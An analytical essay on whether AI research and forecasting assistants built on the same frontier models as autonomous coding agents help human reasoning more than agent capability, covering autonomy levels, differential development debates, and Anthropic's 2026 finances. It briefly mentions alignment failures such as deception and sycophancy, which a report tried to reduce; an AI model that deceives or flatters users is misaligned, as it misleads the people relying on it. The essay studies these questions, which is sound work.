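# Whether AI tools that support human reasoning help differentially when they run on the same frontier models as autonomous agents

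## What augmentation products share with autonomous agents

Many AI products that help people reason, such as research assistants and forecasting aids, run on the same general-purpose models as AI systems that work largely on their own. Elicit, a research assistant, finds and summarises scientific papers for people reviewing a literature. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has an agent mode that edits files, runs commands and corrects its own errors until it finishes a task. Both products adopted the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November 2025, within days of its release by Anthropic.

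One training effort at Anthropic, which produced Claude Opus 4.5, improved a tool for reading papers and a tool for writing software in the same week. Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5* reports that 96.5% of the answers the model extracted from papers were accurate, against 89.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that 62% of the claims in its reports had good support, against 54% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GitHub (2025) found in early testing that Opus 4.5 beat its internal coding benchmarks with half as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Both companies chose and ran their own tests, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

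Critics say that reasoning tools built on the same frontier models as autonomous agents mainly help pay for faster AI progress in general, while builders say the tools help people keep up with that progress. Both claims depend on which parts the two kinds of product share.

### The layers of an AI product

The bottom layer is the chips, processors in data centres that do the arithmetic. Anthropic uses them for a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn incoming text into outgoing text. The next layer is the API (application programming interface), the paid interface through which outside companies use a laboratory's model in their own products. A developer's program sends text and the model's name, and gets text back.

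Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the launch price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A request that sends 200,000 tokens and returns 5,000 therefore costs about $1.13, whether it summarizes research papers or processes program code. Three cloud platforms also sell access to the model, so customers who connect by different routes can still run identical parameters. Anthropic has kept to this pattern with newer models, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises one model at one list price for software engineering, agents, scientific research and financial analysis.

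Elicit and Copilot share all of these layers with autonomous agents, along with the shortages. When Opus 4.5 came out, Elicit emailed its users to say that the model had limited capacity and that people outside the higher-priced plans would have to wait for it.

The products differ in their scaffolding, the software built around a model's API to give the model tools, memory, search and a sequence of steps. Consensus, another literature assistant, has scaffolding with four parts, according to OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API to complete weeks of research* (2025). One part breaks the user's question into steps, another searches an index of more than 220 million papers, a third reads the results, and the last combines the findings into an answer. If no study meets the quality threshold, the user gets a message saying so instead of an answer. A coding agent's scaffolding supplies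 other things, such as a file system and a way to run tests. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, can split a large job among several copies of itself, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software).

Their interfaces also differ, which changes how the user and the machine divide the work. Elicit lets users inspect and edit every intermediate step of a report, while Devin users hand over a task and review the finished code change.

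A test from August 2026 gives a rough idea of how much these upper layers contribute. For *BioDecisionBench*, Elicit wrote 40 tasks based on 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences, and three AI models graded the answers against detailed rubrics. Elicit's Research Agent scored 76.6%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two general models without Elicit's scaffolding, scored 68.7% and 66.3%. Elicit attributes its lead to a short routine in which one model drafts an answer, another criticises the draft using a guide to common reasoning errors, and the first model revises. In preliminary results without that routine, Elicit did no better than the other systems.

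Elicit wrote both the test and the guide, so the eight-point lead may overstate its product's advantage. Even if the lead is accurate, a general model alone gets most of the score, and the routine that adds the rest is simple enough to work in a coding agent too.

Because the model sits behind an API, a company can replace it without rebuilding its product. In June 2026, Cognition removed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from Devin after a US government directive to suspend access to the model, and kept Devin running on others, including GPT-5.5. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, according to Cognition's *Update on Claude Fable 5 in Devin* (2026). Literature assistants also mix models. Elicit uses different versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process, according to Times Higher Education.

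### Training compute and inference compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It begins as a network with random parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text and code. After every batch, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help with prediction.

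Post-training then turns the predictor into a usable assistant. The laboratory trains the model on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The laboratory never sets aside separate parameters for literature review and coding.

To serve the model, the laboratory freezes the parameters and copies them onto many chips, which process customers' requests. Training compute is the computation used to set the parameters, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and the finished model uses about 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. Inference has therefore used about as much compute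 as pretraining once the model has processed 3D tokens for its users. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.) The laboratory pays for a training run once, while its inference bill grows with every request.

The boundary between training and inference is a little blurry in practice. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many attempts, so a training run includes plenty of inference. Extra inference compute can also improve answers without changing the model's parameters. Opus 4.5, for example, has a setting for how much effort to spend on a request. Anthropic reports that at medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, with 76% fewer output tokens. At the highest effort, it used more tokens, though still 48% fewer than Sonnet 4.5, and scored 4.3 percentage points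 higher than Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic also gave the model the two-hour take-home exam it gives engineering applicants. The model outscored every human candidate to date, using a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. Elicit likewise uses more inference compute to improve an answer, by criticizing and revising it.

### A scale of autonomy

An augmentation product is an AI tool meant to improve a person's reasoning or decisions while leaving the person to judge and choose. An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human input. These are two ends of a scale, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides into five levels based on the user's role. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers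 make separately from capability.

In one example, a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The example follows this request through all five levels, keeping the model, the tools and the computer the same.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Examples from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
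| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the user can edit or take over the agent's part at any time | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for obstacles such as log-ins, or for consequential actions | Devin, Manus |
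| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its activity log or switch it off | The AI Scientist, Voyager |

Augmentation products are mostly at levels 1 and 2, and autonomous agents are mostly at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 includes both kinds. Google's research report tool, Gemini Deep Research, is at that level, and so is GitHub's coding agent, so a product's subject matter does not determine its level. The underlying model does not determine it either, since GitHub offered Opus 4.5 in both an Ask mode and an Agent mode of the same chat window.

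The length of time agents can work unattended has grown quickly. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, recalls giving Devin, running on Claude Fable 5, a task at bedtime and waking to find that it had worked for eight hours and made real progress. Alberti says earlier models could stay on a task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". This is a customer's anecdote on the vendor's website, and other tasks may go less well, but eight hours of unattended work is plainly at level 4 or above on the scale.

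A level describes how a product is designed, but people don't always use it as intended. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who accept actions without reading them. The same can happen at level 1, when someone pastes a summary into a memo without reading it.

An augmentation product can also become part of an autonomous agent, in addition to running on the same model. Elicit, a literature assistant, now lets other software call its search and reporting functions. The founder of one venture fund has connected them to scheduled jobs and coding agents that deliver finished research as audio briefings. Researchers at a healthcare communications agency tested the results and judged them reliable enough to use without checking every search.

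### Differential development

The dispute draws on the idea of "differential technological development", a term Nielsen (2024) traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The paper proposes a rule of thumb for moral action, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Differential technological development is one way to follow that rule. It means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other hazards.

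Bostrom's 2019 restatement of the principle, quoted in Wen (2024), includes hazards from nature as well as from technology. Wen adds that the timing of a technology matters, as well as who develops it and in what context. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) take low-emission energy as evidence that managing the timing of technologies can reduce harm, and propose the same approach for synthetic biology and AI.

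Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to individual AI products. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for speeding up chosen applications, including forecasting tools, fact-checking systems, negotiation aids and automated safety research. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls this "differential application development" because it targets what people build with the underlying technology rather than the technology itself. A group that wants to speed up a tool can collect training data for its task, write tests, build scaffolding or persuade a laboratory to devote compute to it. The group can also work on obstacles outside AI, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust among likely users.

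Forethought concedes that companies will build the most valuable applications fairly soon anyway, so efforts to speed them up would in some cases gain only weeks or months. But it argues that even a small gain can change the order in which capabilities arrive. If a risky capability is due in March and a protection against it in May, speeding up the protection by three months would bring it to February, before the risky capability. When both depend on the same model, however, the same work might also bring the risky capability forward. If it did so by two months, to January, the risky capability would still arrive first. The protection arrives first only if the work speeds it up by over two months more than it speeds up the risky capability.

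General acceleration is faster progress in AI capability as a whole, whatever people use it for. An augmentation product may contribute to it in four ways. First, customers pay the product's maker, the maker pays a laboratory for inference, and the laboratory can spend the proceeds on its next training run. Second, products can supply laboratories with data and tests. For example, OpenAI trains the part of GPT-5 that assigns questions to models on signals such as users' switching between them, and Anthropic reports its newest model's score on FrontierCode, a coding test from Cognition. Third, a method that makes a research assistant more accurate may also make an autonomous agent more capable. Fourth, popular products attract investors and new customers to AI generally.

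Defenders of the tools claim three benefits. The first is relative capability, meaning how well people with tools can reason and oversee compared with what AI agents can do. The second is better norms, because people who get used to traceable sources and candid uncertainty may come to expect them, and laboratories may then build them into their models. The third is decision quality, because better evidence and reasoning lead people to choose better than they would alone, which is the purpose Elicit gives for its Research Agent.

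## The objection, the replies and the test for a differential benefit

A reader raised the objection that Elicit could speed up dangerous AI as early as April 2022, when about 1,500 people used the tool each month. Ought, the non-profit that built Elicit, had just published its theory of change, an account of how it expected its work to do good. Ought wanted growing AI ability to be used more for research, long-range forecasting and planning than for persuasion or military robotics. The reader, who liked Elicit, replied with two worries. The tool might make companies, militaries and governments more competent without making them more careful. It might also speed up capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, more than safety research, which tries to stop them from doing harm. The reader doubted that Ought could control any of this, since rivals could easily copy a public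 product.

Ought answered that careless users would reason better with Elicit than without it, and so would notice more of the unintended consequences of their plans. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, makes a similar case in its profile *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025). It guesses that truly malicious actors are rare and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed coordination. Ought's reader remained uneasy because important actors seldom care enough about large risks, even those that people can predict and plan for fairly well, like pandemics. That complaint seems fair. One of 80,000 Hours' own examples of bad judgement is that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades, and those institutions already had the forecasts.

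Ought granted that Elicit would contribute something to capabilities research, but it expected two benefits to outweigh this: more and better thinking about catastrophic risks, and a shift towards AI systems whose reasoning steps people can check. It also argued that anyone who fears a large effect on capabilities must believe that Elicit is very useful, and that a tool that useful should help safety research a lot too. Ought planned to concentrate on safety researchers, especially those doing conceptual work, though it admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well.

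That August, a questioner raised this objection in Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. The questioner said that high-quality reasoning is close to the most general ability anyone could build, and that people could also use it to plan military robots. Ought replied that every tool is somewhat useful outside its purpose, but probably less useful than a tool made for the job. The questioner accepted this for a chess program but still worried about a product whose stated purpose is good reasoning. Ought's remaining safeguard was to monitor use and restrict it where necessary.

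### Whether safety research gains as much

Ought's reply works only if capabilities and safety research gain about equally. Suppose a tool speeds up capabilities researchers by 30% and safety researchers by 10%, and its makers then double those gains to 60% and 20%. Safety research gains more than before, as Ought said it would, but it also falls further behind capabilities research. Different adoption rates can also open a gap, even when the tool helps every user equally. If each user works 20% faster, a field where half the researchers use the tool moves 10% faster, while a field where a quarter use it moves 5% faster.

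Jan Wehner tried to estimate the difference in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast of which research areas AI will speed up tenfold first. Wehner rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, then took a weighted average. Capabilities research scored 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

Feedback contributes most to that gap. A researcher who wants to make training cheaper can measure the cost, but someone working on alignment theory, the study of how to give AI systems the goals people intend, often can't tell whether a new idea is progress. Feedback scores average 7.5 across the five capabilities areas and 3.4 across the five safety areas. Computing power narrows the gap, because safety research needs less of it and so gains more from extra labour. Its weight would have to more than double to close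 the gap.

The scores blend one person's judgements, formed after about a week of thought, with ratings from AI models, and Wehner asks readers to take them lightly. They also concern AI automation in general, so a tool for reading papers may show a different pattern. Still, the result is awkward for Ought. Alignment theory, the kind of conceptual work Ought meant to favour, scored lowest of the ten areas at 4.04, and agent scaffolding scored highest at 7.35.

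More recent evidence suggests that safety research can gain a great deal where progress is measurable. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it kept working on a model 4.5 times larger. But the agents could score their attempts against benchmarks, which much conceptual work lacks. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, written by a safety researcher, also reports larger gains than expected and suggests that their size depends mostly on how empirical the work is. So Ought's assumption of equal gains looks reasonable for experiments with a clear score but doubtful for the conceptual problems Ought cared about most.

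There is less evidence about adoption. Elicit had over 200,000 monthly users by September 2023, and its funding announcement named OpenAI among their employers. OpenAI also employs safety researchers, and the announcement doesn't describe what its staff used Elicit for. This shows only that a public research tool had reached a frontier laboratory within about a year and a half of the original objection.

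By then Ought's own position had changed. In 2022 it had pointed out that a non-profit does not have to make a commercially successful product, and in the *AMA* it guessed that a for-profit would find it harder to balance a product against safety research. In September 2023 it announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public purpose (Ought, 2023). Most of the staff moved to the new company, which kept Ought's mission. The board's main reason for the sale was that Elicit could then raise money and grow. But Ought had promised its reader that it would adjust its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits, and the product now belonged to a company that had taken $9 million from investors.

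### The failure modes in *Cyborgism*

*Cyborgism* (2023), like Ought, aims to speed up safety research, but it treats a tool's usefulness as a source of danger. The essay proposes that alignment researchers work with base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Its main example is Loom, a tool that displays many possible continuations as a branching tree. The researcher prunes the bad branches and extends the good ones, and so supplies the goals and direction. The essay describes three ways the plan could fail to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

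The simplest concern is that the tools don't help much. Most of the evidence for them was anecdotal, and the essay concedes that doing today's work somewhat faster would have limited benefit. Builders who lose touch with their users could also waste all their time on tools nobody needs.

The tools might instead improve agents directly, because most ways of making an AI system more useful also make it more like an agent. The essay compares this to designing a missile. A better shape and a finer aiming mechanism improve accuracy only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind perfectly. To improve it further, the designer installs a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight, so the missile does a little of the aiming itself. Similarly, a system that only answers questions must stay on task, keep track of a long chain of reasoning, have current facts about the world and avoid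 mistakes to answer hard questions well, and an agent needs all of those abilities too.

Even when a person does all the steering, their choices, such as which branches to keep or discard in Loom, leave a record that could be used to train a model to choose without them. According to the essay, the temptation to collect such data will be constant, because automating the person's part saves time and lets the work grow.

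*Cyborgism* presents its third failure mode as the most worrying: the tools stay under human control, but capabilities researchers adopt them. Capabilities research relies on experiments and quick trial and error, while alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, so some tools might suit only alignment research. The essay gives this argument only limited weight, because capabilities researchers have made a lot of progress without much understanding of how intelligence works and might therefore gain a lot from thinking better.

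The essay proposes barriers of increasing strictness. Researchers could avoid public demonstrations and avoid building tools that work without setup. If that isn't enough, they could keep the code private and restrict who gets access, and if the risk still seems too great, they should drop a line of work or close the whole project. The essay acknowledges that the milder barriers will probably weaken as the tools get better at speeding up research. A tool that doubles a researcher's output gives every other researcher a reason to get it.

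Ought and *Cyborgism* agree that a more useful tool has larger effects on both sides. Ought was reassured that the benefits would grow, while *Cyborgism* predicts that control over who gets them will shrink at the same time. *Cyborgism* seems closer to the truth about commercial products. A small research group can decline to demonstrate its software, but a company with paying customers can hardly avoid making a product that works out of the box, and Elicit's early growth came entirely from users recommending it to each other.

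The warning about agents has held up less consistently. *Cyborgism* proposed keeping models that don't pursue goals separate from models that do, and a product built on Claude Opus 4.5 abandons that separation from the start. But laboratories now train agents deliberately and at great expense, so a literature assistant's own contribution to the development of agents probably matters less than it would have in 2023.

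### Peripheral applications and market forces

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt answered the objection for Forethought in March 2025. (Cotton-Barratt had sat on the Ought board that approved the sale of Elicit.) They divide applications by how close they are to the work of improving AI. Automated negotiation, for example, is peripheral. They see only two ways a negotiation tool could change when very powerful AI arrives. It could speed up the arrival by adding to the general excitement and bringing in investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. They expect the net effect to be very small, and much smaller than the good or harm a well-chosen tool does in its own field.

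Their list leaves out payment. A negotiation tool that runs on a frontier model still brings revenue to the lab that developed the model, however far negotiation is from AI research. Being peripheral therefore protects a product from the objection that its methods improve agents, but much less from the objection that its customers pay for the next training run.

80,000 Hours makes a similar argument from size when it says that any extra hype would be insignificant next to the billions already going into advanced AI. That is probably true of nearly any single project, but a project's benefits are also small next to the world's problems, so the relevant comparison is between a project's harms and its own benefits. In the same profile, 80,000 Hours also argues that a project could have an outsized effect on how wisely people decide, and it advises builders to choose safer applications. It prefers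 fact-checking tools to tools for strategic planning or persuasion, and it warns that better forecasting could make AI systems better planners.

Other applications might bring powerful AI noticeably closer. Automating research in one field, for instance, may produce methods that help automate research in others. For these applications, Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having them earlier against the benefit of having more time before powerful AI arrives. Governments could use that time to pass laws, and researchers could use it to finish slow experiments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that the loss from going without good applications grows as AI applications come to drive more of what matters in the world.

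All of this assumes that a deliberate push can change when an application arrives. Forethought describes several ways it might not, even where companies haven't already taken the best opportunities. If an outside group builds a tool first, companies that would have built it may work on something else, so that progress ends up where it would have been anyway. AI may also soon make the work so cheap that doing it early gains little. And a new generation of models can make a tool obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software.

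A deliberate push to build these tools is more likely to have a lasting effect where companies have little reason to build them. Banks and funds will pay for forecasts of prices, as 80,000 Hours notes, but few customers will pay for help with hard ethical questions. Work that depends on human participants or slow biological experiments is also harder for a later, cheaper effort to overtake. The market may take a year or two to catch up, which can be long enough to matter if the tool arrives just before a crisis. Forethought estimates that a deliberate effort could bring neglected applications forward by many months, or even years.

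Market forces reduce both the harm and the good attributable to a product. If a rival would have launched the same literature assistant three months later, on the same model and at the same price, the original product adds only three months of better research for its users and three months of extra revenue for the laboratory. Whether the net effect is good or bad may not change. The defenders' case is therefore strongest for a neglected tool with a small bill for AI use, such as one that helps a few dozen diplomats check compliance with a treaty. It is weaker for a popular general assistant that many companies are racing to build.

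By April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* had concluded that model quality was no longer the main obstacle to many useful reasoning tools. People could build them on existing models but hadn't. This supports the defenders' case, since a tool that works well on today's models doesn't depend on faster progress. But Forethought expects the main obstacles to become computing power, users' trust and the difficulty of telling good answers from merely satisfying ones. If the best tools come to need large budgets for AI-run research and development, their builders may buy far more from the laboratories than they do now.

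### Two tests

The dispute mixes up two questions that are better tested separately. Let H be human capability, how well people with their tools can reason, decide and oversee AI. Let G be agent capability, what autonomous agents can do. A product passes the differential test if it raises H by a larger percentage than G. It passes the net test if the benefit of having it earlier exceeds the harm from faster AI progress.

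The differential test is close to a goal in Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), that for any given level of general AI capability, AI should be as good as possible at helping people find out what is true. Finnveden contrasts understanding the world, as in forecasting and policy work, with building technology, as in coding and AI research. Building technology usually involves clearer feedback, more precise mathematical models, problems that split more easily into specialised parts, and less political bias. Finnveden sees exceptions to all four differences but thinks they hold often enough that some methods could help understanding more than building.

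Comparing H with G is difficult in practice because percentage changes depend on what is measured. If a tool raises the share of questions a person answers correctly from 80% to 84%, correct answers rise by 5% while errors fall by 20%. A fair comparison requires the same kind of measure for both H and G, such as the number of tasks done correctly in an hour.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose G grows by 2% a month, so a product that adds 1% to G brings later AI systems forward by about half a month. Suppose also that losing a month of preparation counts as 30 points of harm, on a scale that measures harms and benefits in the same units.

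| Invented product | Rise in H | Rise in G | AI arrives earlier by | Gain from having it earlier | Cost of faster AI | Differential test | Net test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 4% | 1% | half a month | 10 points | 15 points | passes | fails |
| Treaty-checking tool | 2% | 0.1% | a day and a half | 5 points | 1.5 points | passes | passes |
| Crisis planner | 1% | 2% | one month | 40 points | 30 points | fails | passes |

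The research assistant raises H four times as much as G, and people are about 3% better off relative to agents. It still does more harm than good, because it leaves half a month less for everything it doesn't speed up, such as legislation. The crisis planner helps agents more than people, but it does more good than harm because it happens to be ready when a government badly needs it.

A better ratio of H to G can also recover lost time. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the first, better AI speeds up further gains in capability. In the second, safe access to better AI strengthens efforts to keep it safe, which for Carlsmith include the ability to restrain AI development. If the research assistant helped a government see a danger and delay a risky system by a month, the delay would be worth 30 points on the invented scale, and the assistant would easily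 pass the net test.

Without such a delay, whether the research assistant is beneficial overall depends on how many points a month of preparation is worth. At 20 points, its benefit and harm are equal. Two people could agree about everything the product does, yet the one who values a month at 5 points should welcome it and the one who values it at 100 should oppose it. Forethought acknowledges that people differ widely on how bad it would be for powerful AI to arrive sooner, and doubts that any single answer to the objection will satisfy all of them.

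## How payments for AI assistants fund frontier training

Whether an assistant brings powerful AI closer depends partly on how its users' money is spent. Suppose a researcher pays the maker of a literature assistant one dollar. The company spends some of it on salaries, servers and marketing, and some on the model behind the product. The split varies between products, but suppose for illustration that 30 cents goes to the model.

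If the company uses Anthropic's own API, Anthropic receives all 30 cents. If it buys the same model through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the cloud platform keeps a share. Anthropic still counts the full 30 cents as revenue and records the platform's share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its reported revenue is therefore somewhat more than it can spend on staff and computing.

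### Inside Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic made its accounts public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company sells shares on a stock exchange. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion, or 55% of that revenue, on compute and infrastructure. Customers were therefore paying enough to cover the whole compute bill. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent $2.334 billion on compute, about twice its revenue of $1.163 billion, and investors had to cover the difference.

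Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that research and development used most of the $8.9 billion of computing, while serving customers used an estimated share of less than a third. At these rates, under 6 of the literature assistant's 30 cents pay for the computing that answers its users, and over 8 cents pay for research and development computing. Research and development includes the final training run as well as experiments, many of which never lead to a product. These figures are averages over all of Anthropic's customers, so one extra dollar may have a different effect.

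A week later Anthropic amended the filing to add the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $16.956 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) gives the costs of computing and staff. Together the two reports show roughly how Anthropic spent the average dollar.

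| Anthropic's costs, July to September 2026 | Billions of dollars | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 9.9 | 58 |
| Staff | 1.7 | 10 |
| Donation matching (a non-cash charge) | 2.0 | 12 |
| Everything else, including the cloud platforms' share | 3.9 | 23 |
| Total | 17.5 | 103 |

The "everything else" line is the total minus the other costs. Without the donation charge, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Staff also cost less cash than the table shows, because $1.1 billion of their pay was in shares. Anthropic spent about sixteen times as much on computing as on cash pay. About half of the computing came from short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, so the 58 cents may fall as cheaper capacity arrives.

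How much a laboratory earns per token also depends on how the user pays. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Simon Willison calculated what a month's use of two coding agents would have cost at API prices. A $100 Anthropic subscription had covered about $1,200 of use, and a $100 OpenAI subscription about $980. Willison is a fairly heavy user, and lighter users get less use for the same fee. Still, a literature assistant billed at API prices brings in far more per token than a subscriber like Willison, so it probably leaves the laboratory more to spend on research for the same amount of computing.

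Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. Revenue has also grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year before. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. These trends can't show whether revenue drives compute spending or the reverse, because revenue pays for compute and compute produces the models that earn revenue.

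### Customers' money and investors' money

A laboratory can fund training directly from the revenue left after it covers the cost of serving customers. Revenue can also fund training indirectly, when it leads investors to value the laboratory more highly and supply capital for chips and data centres.

Cash flow is a better measure of the direct route than operating profit. Anthropic deducts research costs before calculating profit, so it could report no profit while paying for an enormous training run out of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic generated $3.93 billion in cash from its operations and spent $482 million on capital equipment. So it paid for six months of frontier research and had about $3.45 billion left over. Perhaps a third of that surplus came from investors, because Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest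 on its cash (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*).

The indirect route involves much larger sums. In February 2026, Anthropic announced an annual revenue run rate of $14 billion and $30 billion of new capital at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Investors were valuing the company at about 27 times its annualized revenue and supplying about $2 of new capital for each dollar of that revenue. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in late May, at a valuation that Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* puts at $965 billion. The two rounds brought in $95 billion, nearly six times Anthropic's revenue for the half-year.

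Investors were paying for Anthropic's expected growth, which they could judge from its researchers, its unreleased models and the state of its rivals as well as from its revenue. A small product such as a literature assistant adds very little to that evidence, so one more dollar of revenue from it would not necessarily attract another six from investors.

Anthropic had also spent little of the capital. At the end of June it held $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments, according to Kedrosky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compares that $131 billion with the $141 billion the company has raised, which means it had spent only about $10 billion of investors' money. Tully gives a lower balance of $122 billion, which would put the amount spent at $19 billion. By the end of June, Anthropic's revenue since the start of 2025 had passed $20 billion. So although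 investors have supplied far more money, customers have paid for more of what Anthropic has spent.

The capital raised also overstates how much new money has entered the industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing, compete with it and buy its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Some of their investment comes back to them as payment for cloud services.

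In November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026). Tully had expected the sale to raise about $100 billion, though at a higher valuation. Anthropic lists infrastructure, operating costs and hiring among its uses for the proceeds.

### Commitments to buy computing

Anthropic has saved so much cash because it has promised to spend far more. Reports of how much it has promised differ widely. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported an early count from the news site The Information and then covered a draft of the filing. Forlini and Tully took different totals from the public version, and Rijo took a larger one from the amended version.

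| Total | When | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | September 2026 | Compute deals known before the filing | Parekh |
| Up to $750 billion | October 2026, draft filing | Deals with named suppliers, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Parekh |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
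| $630 billion | October 26 | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel | Tully |
| $895.4 billion | November 2, amended filing | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after September 30, nearly all for computing | Rijo |

Even the largest total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). With those, Anthropic expects to pay over a trillion dollars. According to Parekh, OpenAI's commitments were about $750 billion in September.

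*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic will incur about $448 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments before the end of 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion, which also has to cover staff and other costs. The cash it held in June would cover about fifteen months of the commitments. After that, Anthropic will need either much more revenue or money from investors who expect that revenue later.

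Customers have made no matching promise, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can leave at any time. The long contracts make training somewhat less dependent on payments from any one product's maker, because Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not that maker keeps buying from it. But the contracts also make revenue growth far more important to the company, which tells investors that it needs "significant" growth to meet its obligations.

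Suppliers and banks have begun to lend against that growth. The chipmaker Broadcom could provide $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to Forlini. Separately, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. These lenders care about revenue for the same reason shareholders do, so borrowing extends the indirect route.

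Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's building programme that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If so, the extra money from any one group of products matters less than its size suggests.

### The share that comes from augmentation

The available figures break down Anthropic's revenue by payment method, product and customer size, but not by whether it came from augmentation or autonomous agents. According to Kedrosky, about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage through the API. Developers of literature assistants and coding agents both pay this way.

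Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, is the clearest example of revenue from agents. In February its revenue run rate was above $2.5 billion, or about 18% of the company's total. The true share for agents was higher, because outside companies such as Cognition also buy Claude to run their own agents. Anthropic's total run rate more than quadrupled between February and July, so the February figure is dated.

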